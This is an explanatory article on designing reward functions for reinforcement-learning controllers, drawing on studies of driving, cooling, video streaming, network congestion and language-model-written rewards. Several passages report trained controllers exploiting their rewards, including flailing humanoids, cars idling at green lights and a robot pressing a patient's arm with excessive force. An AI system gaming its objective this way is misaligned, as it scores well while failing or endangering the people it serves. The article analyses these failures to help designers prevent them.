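The time gap is the distance to the car in front divided by the automated car's speed. When both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the allowed range is 30 to 180 metres. Outside this range, separate software overrides the controller and brakes or accelerates, and the penalty of 0.6 discourages the controller from relying on the override. The penalty for a six-second gap is 0.03, a twentieth as much.

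The time-gap penalty doesn't apply below 1 metre per second, presumably because dividing by a speed near zero would make it very large. It therefore can't discourage a complete stop. The range penalty and the override do that instead, and the override makes a stationary car accelerate once the gap reaches 120 metres.

This reward includes neither journey time nor the number of cars the road can carry. Lichtlé and colleagues found that a larger maximum gap saved more energy but usually reduced traffic flow. The 120-metre limit, which Jang and colleagues describe as an arbitrary large value, therefore partly determines how much road capacity is lost in exchange for fuel savings. In simulation, with 4% of cars automated and human drivers changing lanes, fuel economy on the recording with the most waves rose by 15.4% and traffic flow fell by 5%. Lichtlé and colleagues tuned the design by grid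 search, trying combinations from a preset list, and trained each version with four to eight random seeds because some runs got stuck on poor solutions.

The 100 cars used the project's other design, which adjusts the speed and gap settings of a car's own adaptive cruise control. Its reward penalises departures from a target speed, which a central server calculates from live traffic data, and has no time-gap term. The team trained one controller for low speeds and another for high speeds, and used simulations to decide what to deploy. The table shows changes relative to traffic with no automated cars, for one of the two speed planner versions the team tried.

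| Controller | Fuel per mile, open road | Speed, open road | Fuel per mile, traffic wave | Speed, traffic wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed | −25% | −28% | −18% | −2% |
| High-speed | 0% | 0% | +1% | 0% |
| Combination used on the road | 0% | 0% | −17% | −2% |

On an open road, with no traffic wave to smooth, the low-speed controller cut fuel use by a quarter because it drove 28% slower, which few drivers would accept. The combination of the two controllers behaves like the high-speed controller on the open road and keeps nearly all of the low-speed controller's savings in a wave. Lowering the weight on fuel might also have sped the car up on the open road, but it would probably have reduced the savings in waves.

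These savings are simulated. Measuring them on a highway is harder than in a building, because the surrounding traffic changes from one morning to the next and depends partly on the automated cars themselves. In an earlier road test, the team recorded the movements of four automated cars and the cars ahead of them, replayed them in the simulator and found only a small difference. That supports the simulator's model of how one car follows another, but it is weaker evidence for the simulation of a whole highway.

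### Video weights that a search program picked

An online video player downloads video a few seconds at a time and chooses the quality of each piece. A higher bitrate looks better but takes longer to download, and if the downloaded video runs out, playback stalls. In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) built a controller to make this choice on Facebook's website. Its reward combined the bitrate, the length of each stall and whether a stall happened. The designers had to set three weights and two exponents.

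The team wanted to beat Facebook's existing method on both quality and stalls, but that goal didn't determine how much quality one stall was worth. So they searched for the five numbers that gave the highest quality while keeping the stall rate below a set multiple of the existing method's. They used Bayesian optimisation, as Dong and colleagues did for their server controller. Each trial required fully training a controller in a simulator that replayed network conditions from more than 100,000 real viewing sessions.

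The search began with 64 random sets of weights and came close to the best available trade-offs within three further rounds. It allowed stalls to increase by up to 5%. Many more of the sets improved picture quality than reduced stalls, so a designer who picked weights by hand could easily have ended up with better pictures but more stalls. For the live test, the team chose weights from the region with the largest reduction in stalls. The team tuned the weights in a simulator that used data from real sessions, without involving live viewers.

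A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight of one penalty while a controller trains. Here the limit applied to the choice of reward, and the reward stayed fixed during each training run. This approach takes far more computing, but it can adjust the shape of a reward term as well as its weight. It also evaluates controllers after training, so a penalty that oscillates during training isn't a concern.

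Before release, Mao and colleagues replaced the neural network with a simple formula that engineers could inspect:

intended bitrate = a × (predicted bandwidth) + b × (seconds of video stored) + c

In simulation, replacing the network with a readable formula made the stall rate 0.8% worse on average but 8.9% worse at the 95th percentile, so most of the harm fell on the sessions that already stalled most. Training such a formula directly, without first training a network, produced a controller worse than the existing method. This suggests that the network helped with learning, even though the learned policy was simple enough to run without it.

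The live test lasted a week and covered more than 30 million viewing sessions worldwide. Average bitrate rose by 1.6% and stalls fell by 0.4%. On slow connections, where choosing a bitrate is harder, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. The gain in bitrate was clear every day, while the improvement in stalls was closer to the noise. People also watched for 0.2% longer. Viewing time isn't in the reward, so this is some evidence that the controller improved the service and not just its own score, though watching longer isn't the same as being better served.

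### A delay target for network cards

When many computers in a data centre send data over the same link, queues build up, delays grow and the network drops packets. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, trained a controller to set the sending rate of each data flow. (A NIC is a network interface card, which connects a computer to the network.) Each copy of the controller has only the history of its own flow and the time that a packet takes to go out and back. Its reward is

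r = −(target − max(D − β, 0) × √rate)²

where D is the round-trip time divided by its value in an empty network. Speed, delay and fairness have no separate weights. The reward is highest, at zero, when the part of D above β, multiplied by the square root of the rate, equals the target. Flows on the same congested path experience roughly the same delay, so they can all score zero only if they send at the same rate, and fair sharing follows from the formula.

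The tolerance β is meant to keep the controller from slowing down unnecessarily, as it did under an earlier version of the reward that had no β. Packets from different flows sometimes collide by chance and raise the delay even when the link has spare capacity. Adding β encourages the controller to speed up until D passes that value. If the rate is measured as a share of the link's capacity, N flows should settle at D = β + target × √N. With the team's values of 1.5 for β and 0.064 for the target, the round trip for 64 flows takes about 2.0 times as long as in an empty network, and for 2,048 flows about 4.4 times as long.

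Fuhrer and colleagues chose β and the target by trying several values of each in simulation. A low β made the controller unstable when there were few flows. A low target also made the controller unstable, because it required queues to be nearly empty, and a high target greatly increased delays. The formula is still lopsided, since the penalty for an idle link is at most 0.064², or about 0.004, per step, while the penalty for congestion has no upper bound. Fuhrer and colleagues note that this makes the controller react more strongly to congestion than to unused capacity.

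The worst failure on real hardware came from slow decisions, not from the reward. The network cards needed a decision within about 2 microseconds. The original neural network was too large for the cards' memory, a reduced version took 450 microseconds, and a still simpler network took 17. In a test with 64 flows, the simplest network used 31% of the link's capacity and lost about 60,000 packets per flow. An engineer who had only this result might have started changing the reward. The team then trained a set of decision trees to imitate the simplest network. The trees needed only 0.9 microseconds, used 86% of the capacity and lost fewer than two packets per flow. In a simulation that gave both versions the same decision time, they performed almost identically.

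On a cluster of 64 computers running standard benchmark traffic, the team compared the learned controller with DCQCN, a widely used method, and with their own version of Google's Swift. When every computer sent to every other over 2,048 flows, the learned controller lost 1.2 packets per flow, against 26.7 for DCQCN and 6.5 for Swift. When many computers sent to one, DCQCN carried slightly more data but with much longer delays. With very small messages, the learned controller reacted too quickly to congestion and slowed down when it didn't need to, a problem that β had only partly corrected.

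### How much the lack of reported failures shows

The published accounts of the cooling, video and network controllers include no confirmed case of a live controller raising its reward while the operator's real goal got worse. The closest case is the chiller set to 47 °F, which may have been a real improvement. The failures these accounts describe are limits that were too tight, a model that ignored its inputs and software that was too slow. Nearly all the well-documented exploits of control rewards, including the cars on the ramp and the boat circling its lagoon, come from simulators and games.

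The absence of failures in these three systems is weak evidence against the idea that a hand-set objective is bound to fail in the field. A cooling controller ran two real plants on alternate days for three months, and a video controller handled tens of millions of sessions. But three systems are a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, zero failures in three would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

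The published cases are not a random sample. A controller that exploits its reward in simulation doesn't normally reach a plant, and a company has little reason to publish an account of one that failed after release. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) has a chapter on field use, including recommendations, advertising auctions, inventory and physical systems, but describes the evidence from real deployments as narrower than that in the rest of the field. Newer hardware tests can also be very small, such as the 2026 *LoComposition* study of a legged robot, which had five attempts per controller.

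Field tests can also miss an exploit, because they tend to measure the same quantities the controller optimises. A cooling controller that exploited a faulty sensor would show lower energy use and no broken limits, just like a successful one. Telling the two apart requires a measurement from outside the objective, such as Facebook's viewing time or complaints from a building's occupants.

These systems also had safeguards. The cooling plant could return to its old rules, the cars had software that overrode unsafe gaps, and Facebook's engineers could read the formula they released. A flawed reward does less damage with such safeguards in place, so a good record in the field is evidence about the reward and its safeguards together. An operator who copied only the reward would have much less reason to expect the same result.

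## Trial and error, and other ways of choosing reward terms and weights

Facebook's engineers used a search program to pick their weights, but most designers work by hand. They write the reward as a weighted sum, train a controller, watch what it does, change a weight or add a term, and train again. Knox and colleagues found that every driving publication they surveyed had used this method. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 experienced practitioners had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

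A designer who works this way sees only the situations that come up in testing, and only the behaviour that one learning algorithm produces.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues studied the effects of both limitations with a deliberately simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, after which it must return to the water. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

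Thirty people from four American research universities each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. On average they tried about four different rewards before submitting one.

Booth and colleagues then used a planning method to find the best policy for each submitted reward, so poor learning could not affect the result. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 experts (53%) had written a reward for the wrong task.

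One participant set the reward at 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the order of the values seems reasonable. If the food is nine steps away, an agent collects 2.7 on the walk there and 10 over about ten steps of eating, then loses 9 on the walk back, when it is hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while an agent that never leaves the water gets 0.3 per step.

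Most of the experts (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Almost all (97%) also added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task from a reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise.

To test whether a reward suits only one algorithm, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. They then repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Many of those rewards were ones no engineer would choose, but the result was similar for 107 rewards that the experts had written. When Booth and colleagues changed the algorithm, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The scores covered the whole of training, so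 they partly measure how fast an agent learned, which may matter less to an operator who can train for as long as necessary in a simulator.

The experts also overfitted their rewards to their own algorithm and settings. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Better" meant at least about four more fed steps per 200, a fairly low threshold, but some differences were much larger. With one algorithm, one participant's discarded reward kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per run, compared with 0.2 for the submitted one.

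An engineer working on a real controller would have more than an hour, but would also have more than four numbers to set and usually no exact way to check them. Booth and colleagues advise designers to write two versions of the reward, one to define the problem and one to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then change the second version freely and score every controller on the first. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) sets out a more orderly process, from objectives to features to the reward. A designer can also check a reward against an expert's ranking of recorded runs, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which the next section covers.

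### Treating the written reward as evidence

If experts often write rewards that work only in the situations they had in mind, a controller could allow for that. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence about the true objective. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the settings they have in mind. Any other reward that would have produced the same behaviour in those settings is then about as likely as the written one to be the true reward.

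Let w be a possible set of true weights, and let φ be the totals of each reward term (such as distance travelled on grass) that the written reward leads to in the designer's settings. The probability of w is then

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of the weights w before considering the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) corrects for weights that would give a high score to almost any behaviour. The controller draws a sample of weights from the resulting distribution and chooses the plan whose worst score across the sample is highest.

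In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map contains only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later meets lava. The written reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive through. But every weight on lava produces the same behaviour on the training map, so the written reward carries no information about lava. Because some of the sampled weights penalise lava heavily, the robot goes around it.

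The invented server could have the same problem. Suppose an engineer tunes its reward on quiet nights, when even the slow speed finishes every request on time. The value of c then makes no difference, so setting it to 5 is no evidence that the operator cares little about lateness. When traffic picks up, a controller that uses 5 as the true weight runs slow and makes every request late. A controller using inverse reward design might treat 10,000 as equally plausible, plan for that value, and run fast, which keeps the promise to customers but wastes 25 W.

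Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this over-caution. Their robot avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest using the uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a reward term can change which plan has the best worst case. The constant makes no difference to a controller that maximises the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the behaviour expected on the training map worked best.

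The method reliably avoided lava when the robot had a separate indicator for each type of ground, and did nearly as well when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava indicator. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the designer wrote the reward for those labels. In that case, the method had to find weights on the raw readings that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and estimate how uncertain those weights were. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms, and it has to solve many planning problems to estimate the probabilities. Both could be serious obstacles for a cooling plant.

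### Designing for one environment at a time

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) used the same idea to make the designer's work easier. A designer who wants one reward for five environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. With this method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment. The method then multiplies the evidence from all five to estimate the common reward behind them, and the robot plans with the average of that estimate.

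In tests of the new method, 30 online workers set weights for a grid world, and 60 set them for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. The method took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for everything. Its regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan, was 69.8% lower in new environments.

The advantage depends on how well the problem divides. In one follow-up study, which used a grid with five types of terrain, the method helped most when each environment contained three or four types. When every environment contained all five, the designer faced the full trade-off each time and gained little. With only two types per environment, both methods were easy. The time saved was significant only with five environments, not with three, seven or nine, although regret stayed lower throughout.

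Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired path and asked them to find weights that produced it. A real designer must also decide what good behaviour is, so these savings may not carry over to engineering work.

### Searching for situations that expose a fault

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) automates the choice of environments. The program keeps a sample of weights that fit everything the designer has written so far. It searches many candidate environments for the one where the designer's answer should narrow the sample most. The designer corrects the reward for that environment, and the program repeats the search.

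Suppose that values of 50 and 1,000 for c are both still plausible for the server. Both lead to the middle speed at ordinary traffic levels, so watching the server at those levels can't show which is right. If heavier traffic made 5% of requests late at the middle speed, with power unchanged, a c of 50 would still lead to the middle speed, but a c of 1,000 would lead to the fast one. An operator who has promised that at most 2% of requests will be late will choose the fast speed, which rules out 50.

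He and Dragan tested the program on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane and whose reward had six terms. They compared the program with picking environments at random and with picking the most crowded ones. Crowded roads were less useful, probably because earlier versions of the reward already handled them. In one case, the program proposed a road with only two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

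Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards with each of the three methods. The rewards designed with the program led to the fewest violations from a list of seven, which included collisions and leaving the road. Some of the problems the program exposed, including several near misses, weren't on the list, so a test that counted only listed faults wouldn't have caught them.

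The program needs a supply of realistic environments and a fast way to compute the best behaviour for each candidate reward. He and Dragan computed it with a planner. Training a new controller for every candidate would make the search far too slow, and they leave that problem open.

### Calibrating weights on measurements

When a machine has few settings, an engineer can measure all of them and check whether the reward is highest at the right one. *K8S Power Irrigation* does this for a controller of processor frequencies. It measures delay and power for a range of services and workloads at many combinations of two frequencies, one for the processor core that runs a service and one for the memory circuits that all cores share. For each workload, it finds the combination that uses the least power while meeting the delay target. It shapes the reward to peak there, drop sharply when the target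 is missed, and decline gently when the frequencies are higher than necessary.

The controller makes a large adjustment first and a small one second. The reward for the second step, leaving out one small penalty, is

r = 1 − |g| + w₁(1 − a₁) + w₂(1 − a₂) if the target is met
r = −(2 + g) if it is missed

The term g is the gap between the delay and the target, as a percentage of the target, rounded to steps of 10%. A gap of less than 5% counts as zero. The core frequency a₁ and the shared frequency a₂ each run from 0 at the lowest setting to 2 at the highest. The designers set w₂ to twice w₁ because the shared circuits use more power, and they compared three pairs of weights. The table shows the formula's result for each pair.

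| Weights (w₁, w₂) | On target, lowest frequencies | On target, highest frequencies | Target missed by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | −2.1 |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −2.1 |
| 1, 2 | 4.0 | −2.0 | −2.1 |

The designers chose the last pair because it gave the clearest peak. With the smaller weights, the reward hardly fell when the frequencies were too high, so the controller had little incentive to lower them. But with the larger weights, when a service needs the highest frequencies to meet its target, meeting it scores only 0.1 more than missing it by 10%. The first step has a stronger incentive because its reward includes an extra term for delay. The designers compared the pairs by plotting the reward over their measurements and did not train a controller with each, so nobody knows whether the narrow margin matters in practice.

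Across the tests, the controller used 23–30% less power than a processor always running at its highest frequencies, and missed its delay targets less than 2–3% of the time. In the hardest test, 14 services shared a processor and their workloads changed every minute. The controller saved 22.6% and missed the targets 2.41% of the time, and no service missed its target more than 6% of the time. In another test, where one service competed with background work for memory, the controller saved 28.0%, compared with 28.9% for the best settings measured.

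A simpler controller that adjusted the frequencies in a single step did worse with an equivalent reward, so good calibration evidently doesn't guarantee good learning. It saved about 20% on average when services ran alone, and it always missed one service's target, with delays averaging 58% too long.

All these tests replayed stored measurements rather than acting on a live server. The monitoring system can take up to 30 seconds to report a change, so a live controller might react too late to sudden jumps in traffic. The method also requires enough measurements to know the right answer for some services in advance. It is useful for services that nobody has measured, and the designers kept eight services out of training for the final tests.

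### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, several research groups have used language models to automate this trial and error. The model receives a description of the task, usually with the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains a controller on each, keeps the reward that worked best, and returns the results to the model, which writes a revised set. In one round of Eureka, an early example, the model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The resulting controllers' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

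*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced a benchmark called BIRD to compare such systems under equal conditions. The researchers tested six published methods on up to 21 simulated control tasks, using 40 training runs per search for nearly all of the tasks. A method called REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards and combines them, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. Most of the differences among the other methods were too small to be clear.

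The researchers also switched 30 design choices on one at a time, and only four clearly helped:

- ranking rewards by how often the controller succeeds at the task
- judging each reward by the point in training at which its controller scored highest on that reward
- summarising the results before returning them to the model
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation

All four concern how the search handles its results. Adding advice about reward design to the model's instructions, for example, had no clear benefit. When the researchers added a few simple choices to an existing method, the two resulting versions outperformed all six published ones.

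The models mostly wrote weighted sums, as human designers do, and in later rounds they mainly adjusted the weights, with smaller and smaller gains. A language model can therefore try many more weights than a person would, but it still needs a way to judge the results, and the study found serious faults in the judging.

Two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained controllers and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. Of 67 controllers for simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl, 9 earned more than 75% of the reward supplied with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and clips of such controllers show them flailing. The researchers then wrote two controllers by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained ones. The supplied reward was therefore exploitable,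 and a better search for reward functions that increase it would not have fixed that.

A more worrying case was a simulated robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the supplied reward but poorly on a separate reward based on human preferences. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. They agreed well about completion (correlation 0.83) but less well about naturalness (0.54). The humanoid result probably holds anyway, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids were the lowest possible. The force on the patient's arm comes from the simulator and doesn't depend on the raters.

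Some of the systems replace the measured score with a second model's ratings of video frames. For the most successful controllers, these ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the error of the human raters. Neither people nor models can see contact force in a video, and speed is hard to estimate when a robot moves strangely. The researchers therefore recommend giving the second model the measurements that determine success as well as the video frames.

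## Checking a reward function before any training

Training a controller to test its reward function can take days, and a bad result may come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward. A designer can find many faults sooner by imagining a few runs, adding up the reward each would earn and checking whether better runs earn more. Knox and colleagues built eight checks largely around this idea. They designed them for driving, but the checks apply to any controller.

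1. Look for terms that reward a way of working instead of a result. This is reward shaping, and it is safe only in special forms such as the potential-based bonus. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a driver who is swerving.
2. Take two runs that everyone would rank the same way and compare their returns. Suppose the invented server's reward subtracts power and a penalty for each late request, but a request that never finishes doesn't count as late. Switching the server off then scores 0, while the middle speed scores below −75.
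3. Compare a safe option with a gamble and find the level of risk at which they score the same. On the server, the fast speed is safe and the middle speed is a gamble, because some requests will be late.
4. If trained controllers behave badly in a consistent way, score a run with the bad behaviour and the same run without it. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, describe simulated cars that sometimes learned to wait at green lights. An older reward paid them at every step for driving at the recommended speed, which at a red light is zero, so waiting for the next red was easy money.
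5. List the outcomes that the reward leaves out, since it is indifferent to them. If a cooling plant's reward covers only power and temperature, restarting a chiller every five minutes costs nothing.
6. Look for two terms that measure the same outcome. At a steady rate of traffic, a server's average queue is proportional to its average delay, so a reward that penalises both counts the same waiting twice.
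7. Ask whether anyone tuned the reward by watching controllers train. An engineer who raises the lateness penalty because a half-trained controller is often late may end up with an over-cautious one when training finishes. Knox and colleagues accept such tuning for shaping that the designer keeps separate, or when the behaviour has taught the designer something new about the task.
8. Write down the whole problem, including the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end a run. A discount factor of 0.99 looks about 10 seconds ahead if steps last a tenth of a second, and 100 minutes ahead if they last a minute.

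Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault. Failing one of the others is a warning.

### How much risk a reward allows

The comparison with a gamble needs three returns. For a car, they are the return for staying parked, the return for arriving, and the return for a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying parked score the same when

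G(parked) = p × G(arrived) + (1 − p) × G(crashed)

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash at this indifference point:

p / (1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crashed)) / (G(arrived) − G(parked))

The distance per crash is the number of completed trips per crash plus 0.5, times the length of a trip, because the car also covers half a trip before each crash. Suppose arriving scores 100, a crashed trip −200 and staying parked 0. Driving and staying parked then score equally on average at 200/100 = 2 completed trips per crash, which with 10 km trips is 2.5 × 10 = 25 km per crash. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 26 km should drive rather than stay parked.

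Knox and colleagues compare such figures with human crash rates. They estimate the rate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the sober rate for that age by 37, which gives roughly one crash per 2,000 km. To rule out driving worse than that on 10 km trips, a reward function would have to score a crashed trip at about −19,950.

The same calculation can show when a reward function makes the controller too cautious. On the server, the middle and fast speeds score the same when the share of late requests is 25/c, where 25 is the power saving and c is the penalty. With a penalty of 10,000, the fast speed therefore scores higher once more than 0.25% of requests are late, although the operator accepts 2%.

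If a crashed trip scores higher than staying parked, there is no indifference point, and driving wins however often the car crashes.

### A survey of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten had published its reward, discount factor, step length and ending conditions in full, so they relied mostly on writing to the authors.

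Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. The shaping terms included penalties for straying from the middle of the lane and for having the turn signal on. Of the 13, eight were studied in detail, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true objective.

Nine of the ten detailed cases allowed a comparison between crashing and staying parked. In seven of them, a trip that ended in a crash halfway earned more than staying parked. The table gives the undiscounted returns for five of the nine.

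| Task | Parked | Crashed halfway | Arrived | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31 | 1.02 km per crash |
| Turning at a junction | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km per crash |
| Town driving, 2017 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | None |
| Town driving, 2018 | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 | None |
| Roundabout | −50 | 602 | 1,225 | None |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints −516, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Its figure of 1.02 km includes that part.)

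The 2018 reward gives the car points equal to its speed in km/h ten times a second, so at 60 km/h it collects 600 points per second. Hitting another vehicle subtracts 100 points, which equals the reward for a sixth of a second of driving at that speed. The designer may have thought of 100 as a large number, and it is larger than the 60 points the car receives in a single step.

None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. The strictest, for driving through a crowd, would favour driving even if the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as the teenager.

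These figures are based on assumptions about trip lengths and speeds, though in most cases changing them makes little difference. The crowd reward is more sensitive because staying parked loses 1 point per second until the time limit. That limit is 120 seconds, but if it were above 39 minutes, crashing would score higher than waiting. One of the seven rewards that favoured crashing was written for a racing game, where a crash matters much less.

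### Driving rewards since the survey

The detailed cases date from 2020 or earlier. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most driving papers still summed their reward terms, either without weights or with weights often tuned by hand. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists pointing along the road and steering smoothly among the common terms. Smooth steering may matter to passengers, but the term for pointing along the road rewards a particular way of driving.

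Some newer designs have dropped most of this advice. In Jaeger and colleagues' design, the reward is proportional to the distance covered, up to 100 for a complete route. Lesser faults such as speeding reduce the reward while they last, and a collision ends the run and subtracts 1. Because a car can never collect more than 100, it gains nothing by waiting at green lights. With small training batches, cars trained on this reward scored 21 on a standard benchmark, compared with 34 for cars trained on the older shaped reward. With batches four times as large, they scored 38, compared with 2 for the shaped reward. A designer with enough computing power may therefore not need the shaping.

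The new reward still fails the comparison with a parked car, because a crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and staying parked scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small to avoid the standstill problem, where a policy early in training would score lower by setting off than by staying parked.

The reward that Cornelisse and colleagues used is a little better. A car that crashes and stops scores −0.75, which is less than a parked car scores, but three completed trips offset four such crashes.

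Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to drive a real one. Each car earns 0.25 points for every waypoint it reaches, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart. In a collision it loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is drawn at random between 0 and 1 to produce a mix of careful and careless drivers. At C = 1 and 36 km/h, the penalty is 2 points, the same as the reward for eight waypoints, so driving beats staying parked if the car covers more than about 400 metres per crash, ignoring some very small terms.

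The indifference point only determines when a car should refuse to drive, so a low figure like this doesn't mean that the trained cars will be reckless. The Tartu reward is modelled on that of Gigaflow, an earlier system that reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents.

But a small time penalty also affects choices during a trip. If the reward with 100 for arriving and −200 for a crashed trip also subtracted 1 point per minute, a car would accept an extra 1% chance of crashing to save three minutes. Better terms can reduce collisions. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added a measure of risk to a driving reward, and the collision rate in dense traffic fell from about 62% to 38.8%, which is still far worse than any human standard.

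Later work has therefore improved shaping in some cases but has hardly improved the penalty for a crash. Papers also vary in how clearly they report their rewards. Sisask and colleagues publish all their coefficients, but they couldn't be sure how Gigaflow treated stop lines because the Gigaflow paper contains conflicting statements.

### An audit of one published formula

A reward with published coefficients takes only a few minutes to audit. *NL-CPS* (Alam, Ullah and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that makes a single decision when someone sets up a Kubernetes cluster: which machine will host the control plane, the software that coordinates the cluster's machines. Because there is only one step, the return equals the reward and discounting has no effect.

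The reward starts at 100 and changes with six measurements. Three of them concern pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs software. The last column shows 1, the penalty for one percent of pods failing to start, divided by each of the other coefficients.

| Measurement | Effect on reward | Worth one percent of failed pods |
|---|---|---|
| Response time of the control plane | −0.5 per ms | 2 ms |
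| Time to create a pod | −5 per second | 0.2 s |
| Processor use above 85% | −3 per point | 0.33 points |
| Memory use above 80% | −2 per point | 0.5 points |
| Pods created per minute, above 100 | +0.1 each | 10 per minute |
| Share of pods that fail | −100 × share | – |

The penalty for a complete failure is 100 points, enough to make the controller strongly prioritise a working cluster over marginal gains in performance, as Alam and colleagues write that it does. But when one percent of pods fail, the penalty is only as large as that for 2 ms of response time, which few operators would notice.

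Suppose one machine creates 300 pods a minute and none fail, while another creates 450 a minute and 10% fail. If everything else is equal, the faster machine gains 15 points for speed and loses 10 for failures, so it scores 5 points higher. These speeds are realistic, since throughput under the heaviest load ranged from 301 to 677 pods a minute in the tests on real clusters, a spread worth 37.5 points.

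This is a calculation, and nobody has reported the controller making such a choice. In Alam and colleagues' measurements, weak machines were slow and also failed to start 20–60% of pods, so the terms for speed and failure both favored stronger machines. On the real clusters, the controller picked machines with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, which seems sensible. The weights would matter for a machine that was fast but unreliable, perhaps because of a poor network connection.

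Raising the failure coefficient is an obvious repair, but the coefficient would have to exceed 3,750 for a one percent failure rate to outweigh the whole measured spread in throughput. In a trial with 40 pods, one chance failure would then lower a machine's score by 94 points and could rule out a good machine. It would probably be better to exclude machines whose failure rate is clearly above a stated limit and rank the rest on speed.

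The audit also shows that response time, creation time and pods per minute overlap. All three partly measure how quickly the control plane works, so speed has more total weight than any single coefficient suggests.

### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

An operator may be unable to say what a late request is worth and still know which of two recorded days went better. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced in 2025, measures how well a reward agrees with such judgements. A person ranks a set of runs, the reward ranks the same runs by their returns, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

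σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

For example, a reward might give 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option, which succeeds 90% of the time and crashes the other 10%, is worth 4 on average. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The reward and most people agree on the other five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

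The formula counts every pair equally, however serious the disagreement. With 12 runs there are 66 pairs, and a reward function that got only the gamble wrong would still score 0.97. A designer should also look at which pairs disagree.

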